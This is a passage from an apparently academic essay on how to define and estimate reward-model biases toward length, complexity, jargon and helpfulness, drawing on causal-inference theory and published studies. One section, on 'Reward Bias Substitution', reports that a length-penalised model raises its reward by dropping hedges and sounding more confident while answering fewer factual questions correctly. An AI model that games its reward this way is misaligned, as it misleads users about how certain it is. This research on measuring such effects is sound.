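Benchmarks had a similar problem. AlpacaEval has a language model compare a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline system. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate was 22.9 per cent when it was asked to be concise and 64.3 per cent when it was asked to be detailed. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the system, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. It also raised the rankings' correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote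 on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The corrected win rate estimates the effect of the system, not of length, though it is sometimes taken as a measure of length bias. Dubois and colleagues want to know how good a system is, and treat length as an undesirable path by which the system affects the judge. Their method removes whatever the regression attributes to that path, which can include useful information. It also needs the system's answers to overlap in length with the baseline's. If a system always writes much more than the baseline, there are no answers of equal length to compare, and the regression has to extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests asking systems for shorter or longer answers where overlap is missing.

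Correcting for length can move AlpacaEval's win rate further from human preferences. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked GPT-4 for brief answers with only the most crucial points. Human judges preferred these to the ordinary answers 10.8 per cent of the time. AlpacaEval's win rate for them was 16.0 per cent uncorrected and 35.2 per cent with length control. The brief answers presumably left out information people wanted, and the correction treated much of that loss as an effect of length alone.

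### Total effect and effect with content fixed

"The effect of length" can mean two things. The total effect is the change in score when a response gets longer in the way responses usually do, including the effect of any information the extra words add. The direct effect is the change in score when a response gets longer but its content stays the same.

They can have opposite signs. Imagine a reward model that adds 0.4 points for every new fact and subtracts 0.02 for every extra word:

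change in score = 0.4 × new facts − 0.02 × extra words

The informative egg answer adds 20 words and three facts (which yolk nine minutes gives, the time for a soft yolk, and the use of cold water). The padded answer adds 20 words and no facts:

informative answer: 0.4 × 3 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.8
padded answer: 0.4 × 0 − 0.02 × 20 = −0.4

If responses in a dataset typically gain two facts with every 20 words, the total effect of 20 words is +0.4 and the direct effect is −0.4. In a dataset where they gain only one fact, the total effect is zero. The reward model is the same in both cases, so the total effect depends partly on how the people or language models who wrote the responses add length.

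A writer usually adds a fact and the response gets longer, so it is also a little odd to say that length brings information. Hu and colleagues nevertheless describe length as acting mainly through information. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) instead treats content and length as factors that may affect each other. The direction of causation does not change the score, because the reward model receives only the finished text, but it does make "total effect of length" a loose name for the effect of expanding a response in the usual way.

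"Length bias" refers to the direct effect. Kim and colleagues define it as a tendency to score longer responses higher even when they are no more informative, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* similarly describes long responses getting high scores regardless of how helpful they are. The word "bias" fits this effect because few people would object to a reward model that preferred the informative egg answer. But much of the early evidence for length bias came from correlations or total effects, which can be large even if the direct effect is zero or negative.

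### Separating information from word count

Hu and colleagues tried to separate added information from padding by dividing response quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information, which they estimate with conditional entropy. In one test, they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. A GPT-4 judge preferred the original more often than the tripled version, and also preferred it to answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details. But when they asked GPT-4 to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly, the new answers won 65.8 per cent of the time.

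When GPT-4 simply wrote to a word limit, its win rate against the ordinary answers rose from 21 per cent at an average of 146 words to 71 per cent at 708 words, then fell to 67 per cent at 913.

These tests have weaknesses. Conditional entropy may not capture what a reader would call information, and pasting an answer three times makes it look broken as well as long. A more ordinary kind of padding gives less uniform results. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five language models as judges on 50 pairs in which one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added nothing that should make it better. A score of +1 means that the judge always preferred the longer response, and −1 that it always preferred the shorter one:

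| Judge | Preference for padded responses |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Soumik also used 25 pairs in which the shorter response was a truncated version of a complete answer. Every judge chose the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore favoured length when the extra words completed the answer, and slightly disfavoured it when they were padding. The evidence for the second preference is weak, because −0.12 on 50 pairs means that the shorter response won only six more times than the longer one. The differences between judges are much larger. Llama and Gemini Pro seem to have a length bias in the strict sense, at least for this kind of padding.

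### What RATE found about length

Reber and colleagues found that FsfairX's preference for length looks much weaker when estimated with RATE, their double-rewriting method, than with the naive method. They suggest that length bias in reward models may therefore be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation.

This also changes the assessment of OffsetBias, the company NCSOFT's attempt to correct FsfairX. OffsetBias is a big improvement by the naive estimate but a smaller one by RATE's, because FsfairX had less of a preference to correct.

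But when Hu and colleagues scored concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4 with ten reward models, all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. FsfairX, one of the ten, gave average scores of −1.40 to concise answers, 1.83 to ordinary ones and 2.68 to detailed ones. Hu and colleagues present these results as evidence of length bias.

The two findings are compatible if they concern different versions of "longer". GPT-4 was asked for comprehensive coverage when it wrote the detailed answers, so they probably contained more information. For RATE, GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer "but change *nothing* else", which encourages it to use more words for the same content. A reward model whose scores rise with added information but barely change with added words would produce both results. This explanation isn't proven, because the two studies used different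 questions and scales, but Reber and colleagues' printed examples support it.

One of these is an answer from ELI5 about why shaking our limbs after a stretch feels good. The original has about 70 words. GPT-4o expanded it to almost 120, mostly with phrases such as "engaging in an action that helps to ease that stress", then cut the result to fewer than 60. All three versions give essentially the same explanation. The reward model ArmoRM gave the original 0.113, the long rewrite 0.127 and the short rewrite 0.138. Comparing the original with the long rewrite suggests that length raises the score by 0.013. Comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, suggests that length lowers it by 0.011. The shortest version scored highest, so the long rewrite probably beat the original because GPT-4o had improved the prose.

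The same pattern appears in the eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers in the paper's appendix. Comparing originals with first rewrites gives an average length effect of +0.0188. Comparing the two rewrites gives +0.0020, and the effect is negative for three of the eight answers. The second rewrite therefore removes most of the apparent length effect in this sample, though eight answers are too few to establish the size of ArmoRM's preference.

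Some of what RATE removes may not be error. Another of the eight answers lists the advantages of solid-state drives, and its first item is only that smaller form factors are available. GPT-4o's longer version explains this item, and ArmoRM's score rises from 0.134 to 0.174. When GPT-4o shortens the text again, it keeps the explanation that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices, and the score falls only to 0.163. RATE therefore attributes 0.010 to length and leaves out the other 0.029. This is right if we want the effect of wordiness, but if we want to know what happens when an answer expands, the explanation is part of the treatment and RATE has left out most of the treatment's effect.

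The procedure doesn't guarantee that content stays fixed, either. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewriting to study verbosity, and the models they tested preferred the longer response 60.1 per cent of the time. In their sample pair, the short response says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one is wordy, but it also recommends at least 30 minutes a day of something like jogging or cycling, and mentions cortisol. If many pairs are like this, the 60.1 per cent figure partly reflects a preference for added detail.

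Bharadwaj and colleagues' result wouldn't contradict RATE's even if all the additions were padding, because they count how often the longer response wins, while RATE averages the differences in score. If padding raised the score by 0.1 in 60 of 100 cases and lowered it by 0.1 in the other 40, the longer response would win 60 per cent of the time, but the average effect would be only 0.02.

### Pairs with fixed content and pairs with fixed length

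Kim and colleagues specify the version of "longer" more precisely than RATE does. They build content-fixed pairs, which have the same meaning but different lengths, and length-fixed pairs, which have about the same length but different content. GPT-4o-mini changes only the length by adding or deleting filler, repeating or removing sentences, paraphrasing, or changing the format. It changes only the content by, for example, removing or replacing details while keeping the response in the same one of five length categories. A trained classifier then checks whether the meaning stayed the same or changed as intended.

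Kim and colleagues took 50,000 pairs of responses from a large preference dataset, all chosen because the preferred response was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write about 945,000 variants. They looked for cases where changing the length alone reversed a reward model's preference. For example, a model that prefers a long response A to a short response B might prefer B once A has been shortened without losing content, or once B has been padded. They called a pair length-biased if more than half of its variants reversed the preference. This was true of 23,651 of the 49,861 pairs they tested, or 47 per cent.

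This is good evidence that length can decide a reward model's preference when content stays roughly the same. But Kim and colleagues had selected pairs where a preference for length was most likely to show, so the share among all pairs could be much lower than 47 per cent. The flip rate also doesn't measure how many points a longer response gains, because a flip depends on how close the original scores were. A change of 0.2 can reverse the order if A leads by 0.1, but not if A leads by 2.

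They used the flipped pairs to train new reward models. When A lost to B after being shortened, they trained the new models to prefer B. This assumes that once two responses are equally long, the reward model's preference reflects their content, although it might reflect tone or formatting. They also trained the new models to prefer original responses to versions of the same length with worse content.

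The training clearly reduced the preference for length. On Chatbot Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, the original reward model agreed with them 24.9 per cent of the time and the retrained one 49.3 per cent. Chance would give 50 per cent, so this result shows that the retrained model had stopped favouring length on these pairs, but not that it could recognize the better response. The language models trained with these reward models provide better evidence of improvement. With the retrained reward model, responses were about 45 per cent shorter on average, yet their ordinary win rate rose from 28.5 to 32.6 per cent and their length-controlled win rate nearly doubled, from 19.0 to 37.2 per cent.

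Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clean separation between content and length. For some additions the boundary is unclear. A worked example may add no facts beyond what the general rule implies, yet make the rule much easier to understand. A closing summary repeats what the reader has just read, which is unnecessary in a short answer but may be useful in a long one. Whoever trains the classifier has to decide whether these count as content.

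Even when the content is fixed, a response can be padded in several ways. *CoLD* (2025) studies reward models that score mathematical reasoning and attributes their length bias to redundant phrasing and verbose transitions as well as to the number of tokens. It therefore combines a penalty proportional to length with a separate module trained to detect a verbose style. A reward model might give higher scores for smooth transitions and lower scores for repeated sentences, and the effect of padding would then depend on how much of each it contained.

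### Reward models that penalize padding

Some recent reward models seem to have the opposite of the classic bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. Each problem had a correct answer (about 171 words on average), a wrong answer (about 184 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words on average). They measured how often each model scored the short correct answer above the wrong one, and how often it did so for the wordy correct answer. If only correctness mattered, the two rates should have been the same.

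Making the correct answer wordier changed how often each of the five reward models chose it. The oldest, based on a model called DeBERTa, chose it much more often. Several newer models chose it less often, so padding a correct answer could make it lose to a wrong one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected it.

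The mathematics test suggests that Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, penalizes wordiness, but a simple correlation would suggest that it favours length. Across the varied responses in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with response length. The difference may arise because longer responses contain extra information, or because the correlation pools responses to different prompts. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to each prompt, the correlations between length and reward averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models.

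Developers can respond to a preference for length by subtracting points for every token, but a shorter response also has several versions. A language model can cut filler, or it can cut facts and qualifications. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on Skywork-Llama-8B's scores minus a length penalty:

adjusted score = score − λ × tokens / 100

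With λ set to 4 or 8, responses got shorter but expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ set to 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Part of the rise in confidence may come from dropping phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" to save tokens. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that when training can no longer raise the score through length, it raises it through other features that the reward model scores highly. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed one bias without creating or strengthening another.

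## Complexity, which can mean several things

People who argue about whether a reward model favours long responses at least agree on what a long response is. A complex response may contain rare words or long sentences, take the reader through many steps of reasoning, or assume knowledge that only experts have. These features often occur together, but an editor can add any one of them without the others. Here are five answers to somebody who asks how to boil an egg:

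| What the editor adds | Answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | Boil the egg for nine minutes. Then cool it in cold water. | 0.5 |
| rare words | Boil the egg for nine minutes. Subsequently immerse it in frigid water. | 5.4 |
| a longer sentence | Boil the egg for nine minutes, then cool it in cold water. | 2.9 |
| steps of reasoning | Boil the egg for nine minutes. Add one if it is large. Add one if it is cold. Then cool it in cold water. | −0.5 |
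| assumed knowledge | Boil the egg until its yolk has gelled. Then cool it in cold water. | 0.6 |

The last column is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, a common automatic measure of complexity that estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which uses it to test whether language models write more complex answers for users they treat as experts, gives the formula:

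grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Rare words raise the grade by almost five years, and replacing a full stop with a comma raises it by more than two. The fourth answer requires the most reasoning but gets the lowest grade, because its words and sentences are short. The fifth is useless to a cook who can't tell when a yolk has gelled, but that hardly affects its grade.

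### What the raters judged

Reber and colleagues took their complexity labels from the HelpSteer dataset. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) use the word in three ways in *HelpSteer*. They introduce complexity as intellectual depth, meaning whether writing the response takes deep expertise or only basic language skills. In their guidelines, they ask raters about vocabulary and sentence structure. When they evaluate finished models, they measure complexity by the Flesch-Kincaid grade.

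The raters scored each response from 0 ("Basic") to 4 ("Expert"). The three lower levels depend on who could understand the response, while the two upper ones depend mostly on who could have written it. If a physicist explains tides clearly enough for a child to follow, the explanation could belong at either end of the scale. No level's description includes steps of reasoning, so the egg answer with two conditions would probably still count as basic.

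Wang and colleagues also trained a language model to answer at a requested level of complexity. When asked what gravity is, the model gave a simple answer about the force that keeps planets in orbit and causes tides, and a complex one about the curvature of spacetime. The two answers differ in their physics as well as their language. Across the test questions, requesting more complexity raised the average grade only from 8.5 to 9.1.

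Only one person rated each HelpSteer response, so nobody can calculate how often raters agreed. Its successor, *HelpSteer2*, used nearly the same scale and had at least three raters per response. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) measured their agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For complexity, kappa started at 0.29. It rose to 0.42 after they clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept the three ratings closest to each other, and to 0.43 after a final round of filtering. This was the lowest figure of the five qualities, while helpfulness reached 0.79. Part of that gap arose because most complexity scores were close together, which tends to lower kappa, and because the final filtering removed responses whose helpfulness ratings disagreed, rather than from confusion about the word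 "complexity".

The newer guidelines include an example response that lists short tips for treating eczema, many of which just name an over-the-counter product such as pramoxine lotion. It has the top complexity score of 4, presumably because of the drug names. It would be one of the simplest responses in the dataset if complexity were measured by sentence length.

### How GPT-4o made responses complex

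In RATE, the meaning of complexity also depends on how GPT-4o responds when asked for it. Reber and colleagues print their rewriting instructions for sentiment and length but not for complexity, though their sample rewrites show how GPT-4o interpreted it. It mostly changed the vocabulary and left the reasoning alone. Where the original says that a football team "made a gift" to a children's charity, the complex version says that the team "bestowed a philanthropic gift". In another sample, the original response explains in five sentences why a passage about separation anxiety isn't biased, and the complex version makes the same five points in the same order, with words like "devoid" and "disseminating".

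The paper's appendix gives ArmoRM's scores for ten such responses, all originally labelled simple. Comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives an average effect of +0.006, with seven of the ten effects positive. Comparing the originals with the first rewrites gives −0.001. Much of the difference comes from a few very short responses that GPT-4o expanded. For example, one original answer is the single word "Drama", which scored 0.098. The complex version, about drama's "myriad forms and multifaceted expressions", scored 0.068, and the simplified rewrite of that version scored 0.083. Both rewrites are longer than one word, so RATE's estimate of the effect of complexity excludes the drop in score from abandoning the one-word answer. The estimate for this response is −0.016, which reflects the ornate wording.

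Over the full dataset, the naive estimates of complexity's effect were much larger than RATE's. In HelpSteer, complex responses tended to be somewhat more helpful (correlation 0.24), so a reward model that responded only to helpfulness would appear to reward complexity in the naive comparison.

Reber and colleagues' test with artificially mixed samples supports this explanation, although it measured the effect of helpfulness rather than complexity. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect on ArmoRM's score grew as helpfulness and complexity became more closely linked. Since half the responses in every sample were helpful, the estimate could grow only if complex responses scored higher than simple ones with the same helpfulness label. Yet the RATE estimate of complexity's own effect on ArmoRM's score was small. The complex responses probably scored higher because of something that came with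 complexity, such as more detail.

Reber and colleagues suspect that OffsetBias's apparent penalty for complexity was an accidental result of the attempt to correct FsfairX. Given how GPT-4o rewrote the samples, the finding is best read as a penalty for elevated vocabulary, which many people would also mark down. It isn't evidence that OffsetBias would penalize a careful argument with many steps.

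Another rewriter might interpret "more complex" differently. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, gave 16 people, mostly scientists, a slider that changed the complexity of a chatbot's answers. When they moved it down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter answer. Panigrahi and August then had several language models answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, ranging from college student to senior researcher. DeepSeek-V3.1 made the answer longer at every step for 99 per cent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model at steadily increasing the share of unfamiliar words, did so at every step for only 46 per cent of the questions, and it increased the number of facts at every step for 33 per cent. Some answers got longer because the model explained things more simply. An experimenter who asked for "more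 complex" answers could therefore end up studying mainly length.

### Experiments with jargon

Jargon is narrower than complexity. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it in the same way as sycophancy and verbosity, using 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. They instructed GPT-4o to use advanced jargon suited to "a technically proficient audience" in one response and common words that a non-expert could easily understand in the other. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters then scored the pairs, and people judged the same pairs.

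The reward models scored the answer with jargon higher in 47.5 per cent of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9 per cent. So the reward models didn't favour jargon, but they marked it down much less often than people did. They also disagreed with the majority of judges on more than half of the pairs. Given these two rates, they would have disagreed on about 49 per cent if their choices had been unrelated to people's. On this evidence, the reward models were no better than chance at identifying which answers people thought the jargon had made worse.

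In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the plain answer says exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the version with jargon mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Lipolysis is the breakdown of fat, so the second answer also names a mechanism that the first leaves out. If a reward model scores the second answer higher, the cause may be the long words or the extra biology.

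People's preferences also seem to depend on how the jargon got there. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, the annotators had chosen that response 54.4 per cent of the time. Technical terms in these ordinary responses may come with technical knowledge. In the rewritten pairs, GPT-4o had added the terms on request, and people mostly disliked them. People could therefore like jargon in ordinary responses but dislike it when it is added in a rewrite, though different people judged different questions in the two cases, so other explanations are possible.

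Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs in which GPT-4o had inserted jargon into the worse response. The models' rate of preferring jargon fell by about 26 percentage points, almost to the human level. Their disagreement with people fell by 17 points (95 per cent interval 3 to 31), and their scores on a general benchmark barely changed. The experiment doesn't test whether the retrained models still reward a technical term when an expert needs one.

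Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a different result for reading difficulty in *EVALUESTEER*. They had GPT-4o answer 24 questions about matters such as religion and family, then rewrite the answers in 16 styles that combined high or low reading difficulty with three other features. Six judges, including two trained reward models, tended to choose the harder text when they had no information about the user, though only some showed a clear preference. One of the reward models was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama 3.1, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had tested a model of the same family and size. The two results are compatible, because a text about family values can be hard to read without containing jargon.

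### A child's question and an expert's

Even an exactly defined edit can improve one response and make another worse. Wang and colleagues note that simple answers help beginners, while complex ones can deepen an expert's understanding. Adding "adipocyte lipolysis" may raise the score when a physiologist asks about exercise and lower it when a child does. Each prompt with each exact text still has one definite score, so this isn't ambiguity in VanderWeele's sense. But an average over both prompts can hide the two opposite effects.

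Political scientists face the same difficulty when they vary several features of a text at once. Egami and colleagues recommend a quantity called the average marginal component effect, which comes from experiments in which people rate profiles made up of several features. In their example of candidate biographies, mentioning military service might help a lawyer more than a teacher. The average marginal component effect of military service is

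AMCE = Σ m(z) × E[ Y(1, z) − Y(0, z) ]

Here z is a combination of the other features, such as the candidate's occupation and family life. Y(1, z) is a voter's rating of a biography that has those features and mentions military service, and Y(0, z) is the rating without the mention. The weight m(z) is the share of biographies with combination z in a population the analyst chooses, which needn't match the biographies in the experiment.

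We can use the same formula for a reward model if we count the kind of person asking as one of the other features. Suppose that a reward model gives these scores:

| | Plain answer | Technical answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's question | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Child's question | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |

A medical reference service gets 80 per cent of its questions from experts, and a homework site gets 30 per cent. The average marginal component effects of technical language are

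reference service: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−2.0) = +0.4
homework site: 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × (−2.0) = −1.1

Technical language changes every score by at least a point, but if exactly two-thirds of the questions came from experts, the average change would be zero, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that technical language has no effect on reward. An experiment with equal numbers of expert and non-expert questions would give an average of −0.5, which is correct for an evenly split population, but neither service has one.

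The two friendliness teams also got averages with opposite signs, but that was because they used different mixes of edits. Here the edit is the same and the prompts differ, which is much easier to fix because the prompts are on record and anyone can report the two effects separately. The average is still useful to a developer who has to choose one reward model for a known set of users.

A reward model has to give the same answer the same score if a child and a physiologist type the same words, so it can treat the two readers differently only if the prompt includes information about who is asking. Ghate and colleagues supplied this information in a user profile, which determined whether the harder text was the right choice. When they gave the best judges only the relevant preferences, the judges chose correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. When those preferences were part of a full profile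 with about 200 statements of the user's values, no judge chose correctly more than about 75 per cent of the time.

Whether a reward favours more complexity can depend as much on how complex the answer already is as on who reads it. *RephQA* (2025) trains language models to answer public health questions with a reward that is highest when the Flesch-Kincaid grade is near 6 and the answer has few professional terms. If the terms stay the same, raising the grade by two increases the reward for an answer at grade 3 and lowers it for an answer at grade 7.

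### Whether sentence length is a better question

We could instead study something narrower than complexity, such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade. It is precise, but like total cholesterol, it combines components that can have different effects. A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade of about 8, and so does one with 25 words per sentence and 1.17 syllables per word. A reward model that rewards long sentences and penalizes long words would score the two texts differently.

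Sentence length alone avoids this trade-off but still has multiple versions. An editor can lengthen a sentence by joining it to the next one, adding a qualification or repeating a phrase. Joining two sentences with "then" comes close to a single version, and it would probably change most reward models' scores only slightly. But a treatment this well defined would answer hardly anyone's question about complexity. The egg answer with the most reasoning, for example, had some of the shortest sentences.

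Egami and colleagues describe this as a tension between how theoretically interesting a label is and how accurately it describes the texts. A broad label makes a finding sound important, but readers may be surprised when they see the texts it covers. For a sentence-joining experiment, "the effect of joining sentences" is a less interesting label than "the effect of complexity", but it is accurate.

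Another option is to keep the broad word and define it by people's judgement. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, treat a feature of a text as a matter of degree that may depend on context. For formality, the degree could be the share of raters who would call a course description formal, given the course. Turning the feature on means drawing texts with a preference for high scores, and turning it off means preferring low ones. Applying this to complexity would fix a distribution of responses, so the effect would be well defined. The phrase "until its yolk has gelled" could also count as complex in a children's cookbook and plain in a catering manual. But the definition would then depend on the raters, and the modest agreement between raters in HelpSteer2 suggests that another panel could define a noticeably different treatment.

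Studying a narrower quality than complexity therefore answers a different question, and whether it also removes the ambiguity depends on how similarly the remaining versions score. The change is often worthwhile. A developer knows what to fix after learning that a reward model gives higher scores to answers with rare words, is unaffected by sentence length, and penalizes unexplained technical terms in answers to beginners. Combining these effects into a single effect of complexity would require weights for the words, the sentences and the readers, and the developer would learn less from the result.

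## Helpfulness, a quality made up of other qualities

An answer about boiling an egg is helpful if it gives the right time, deals with the kind of egg the cook wants, and is clear enough for the cook to follow. If an editor had to make the answer less helpful while keeping it exactly as correct, relevant, complete and clear, there would seem to be nothing the editor could change.

An editor had too many ways to change length or complexity, but has no way to change helpfulness once we hold enough other qualities fixed. Reber and colleagues define the effect of a quality using pairs of responses that are "identical in all aspects except for the attribute". If correctness counts as an aspect, no pair of responses can meet this definition for helpfulness, however well GPT-4o rewrites them.

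People who collect ratings describe helpfulness in much the same way. Wang and colleagues introduced HelpSteer as a dataset annotated for "the various aspects that make responses helpful", and named correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. "Make" here refers to what philosophers call constitution, which they usually distinguish from causation. A drug makes a patient better by causing a later recovery, while a correct cooking time is part of what being helpful consists of.

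Taken literally, though, Reber and colleagues' definition rules out every quality of a text, since length and sentiment, for example, can't change while every word stays the same. So "all aspects" needs exceptions. For sentiment, they are easy to accept, because nobody who asks about its effect wants to hold the words "best" and "worst" fixed. For helpfulness, the exceptions would be qualities such as correctness and relevance, which people measure separately and often do want to hold fixed. Testing whether a reward model rewards helpfulness or only correctness would require changing helpfulness while holding correctness fixed, which may be impossible. Reber and colleagues mention writing style, sentiment and topic as things that should stay the same as helpfulness changes, but not correctness, so they may have intended a looser reading.

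### Race as a bundle of characteristics

Social scientists have long had a version of this dispute about race. To find out whether race affects hiring, wages or prison sentences, they often compare people of different races who are alike in other ways.

Paul Holland, who coined "no causation without manipulation", denied that race could be a cause. As the philosopher Zili Dong explains in *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, Holland separated treatments, such as drugs and diets, from attributes, such as race. An experimenter can define a treatment without mentioning the person who will receive it, but an attribute is part of who the person is, so nobody could change it without changing other characteristics. Dong thinks this view excludes too much, because mass and chemical composition are attributes too, and scientists have no trouble studying their effects.

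The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and much else. A researcher may be unable to change the whole bundle but can often change one stick, or what an observer sees of it. In the best-known experiments of this kind, employers receive equivalent résumés under names that suggest different races. The effect of the name on the chance of an interview is well defined, though a name may also suggest the applicant's class.

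Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a sociologist and legal scholar, objects to the idea that we can isolate race by holding everything else fixed. She argues that in a society organized around race, race partly consists of where people live and how others treat them. Comparing people who match in these respects therefore leaves out much of what the comparison was supposed to measure. She and the philosopher Lily Hu have made a similar argument about sex.

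This argument also applies to helpfulness. If we compare helpful and unhelpful responses that match in correctness, relevance, completeness and clarity, we have removed what we wanted to study. We can also adapt the résumé experiments, because a reward model, like the employer, receives only a text. We could test how signs of helpfulness, such as the closing line "I hope this helps!", affect its score. But an answer with the wrong cooking time can also end with that line, so the test would measure the effect of the sign, not of helpfulness.

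The analogy with race fails because the parts of a response can be changed one at a time. A person's race is tied to their parents, their upbringing and other people's behaviour over many years, and nobody can rerun a life with one of these altered. A response has no past that could affect its score. An editor can correct the cooking time, improve the clarity, or do both, and a reward model will score every combination. Kohler-Hausmann's argument also depends on society's treatment of people making race what it is, whereas a reward model's score doesn't make an answer any more or less helpful to the cook. The objection is right only about the logical point that a whole can't change while all its parts stay the same.

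### Letting the parts change

The main reply is that we shouldn't hold the parts fixed. It relies on Woodward's revised definition of an ideal intervention (2015), which also allows interventions on total cholesterol.

Suppose an editor changes "Boil it for two minutes for a firm yolk" to "Boil it for nine minutes for a firm yolk". The answer is now helpful, and it is also correct. If we treat helpfulness and correctness as separate variables, the edit reaches the score by two routes:

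edit → helpfulness → score
edit → correctness → score

Correcting the time affects reward through correctness, which violates Woodward's original requirement that the edit affect reward only through helpfulness. Any other edit would also violate it, because it would have to work through relevance, completeness or clarity. The revised requirement allows the correction because it is how the editor makes the answer helpful. Fixing the spelling as well would still violate the revised requirement if spelling isn't part of helpfulness.

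This revision answers the claim that helpfulness can't be a cause at all. "Everything else" now means everything outside helpfulness, which fits Reber and colleagues' examples. But the revision doesn't specify which part of helpfulness the editor should change. If an answer is both wrong and confusing, correcting it and rewording it both count as ideal interventions, but they may change the score by different amounts. Helpfulness can therefore still be heterogeneous in the way total cholesterol is. We also can't apply the revised definition until we know what helpfulness consists of.

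### Disagreement over the parts

Dong warns that some concepts are contested, meaning that people disagree about what they consist of and more evidence may not settle the matter. If one person thinks X consists of A, B and C, and another thinks it consists only of A and B, they will disagree about which changes are changes to X. If C has a large effect on the outcome, the effect of X is ill-defined.

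Dong's main example is race. Some people think that a person counts as Black only if at least one parent does. On this view, changing a person's race means changing their ancestors' race too, but on other views it doesn't. In 2013 Alexandre Marcellesi tried to avoid such difficulties by imagining a society with two races whose members are alike in education, experience and everything else that might affect wages. If one race still had fewer of the well-paid jobs, race would have to be the reason. Dong replies that even if this works in the imaginary society, "race" may not mean the same thing there as it does in ours, where people of different races also differ in many other ways. Making a concept precise enough to study may therefore turn it into a different concept from the one we wanted to study.

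People can disagree about what helpfulness includes, just as they can disagree about whether superlatives are part of positive sentiment. Suppose a bereaved user asks how to register a death. An editor adds the legal deadline to the response, which raises its score by 0.6, and a sentence of condolence, which raises it by another 0.5. The effect of making the response more helpful is 1.1 if kindness is part of helpfulness, but 0.6 if it isn't, because the condolence is then an off-target change.

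It is hard even to list all the qualities that make up helpfulness. In the guidelines for HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3. Both get 4 for correctness, which in these guidelines includes completeness, and 4 for coherence, which includes clarity. Both are obviously relevant. Helpfulness therefore changed even though the qualities in the opening example stayed the same. The longer response has a verbosity score of 2 and the shorter one 0, so brevity is evidently part of helpfulness when the user asks for a yes or a no.

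We could add brevity to the list, and keep adding qualities as we find more such examples. But if the list can grow until it covers the whole text, the objection reduces to the trivial claim that a response can't become more helpful unless its words change.

Reber and colleagues would settle such matters in the rewriting instruction. One of their sample instructions is for a "more helpful" response, and another adds "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The longer instruction covers completeness and clarity but not correctness. A rewriter could follow it by adding a paragraph about cold water to an answer that gives the wrong boiling time. GPT-4o also could not reliably make an answer more relevant, because it did not see the prompts.

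### What the ratings can separate

Even people who agree on which qualities make up helpfulness may not have any responses that are high in one of those qualities and low in another. In HelpSteer2, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in the original HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues think the correlation rose because newer models nearly always write coherently, so factual accuracy matters more to how helpful a response is.

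We can work out what this means for anyone who wants the effect of helpfulness with correctness held fixed. If we predict each response's helpfulness from its correctness with a straight line, the share of the variation left over is

1 − 0.943² = 0.11

The estimate has to come from this 11 per cent, so it needs about nine times as many responses (1 / 0.11 ≈ 9) as it would if the two ratings were unrelated. For the original HelpSteer, the same calculation gives a factor of 3.7. Helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1.27 points across HelpSteer2, but only about 0.42 points once we allow for correctness.

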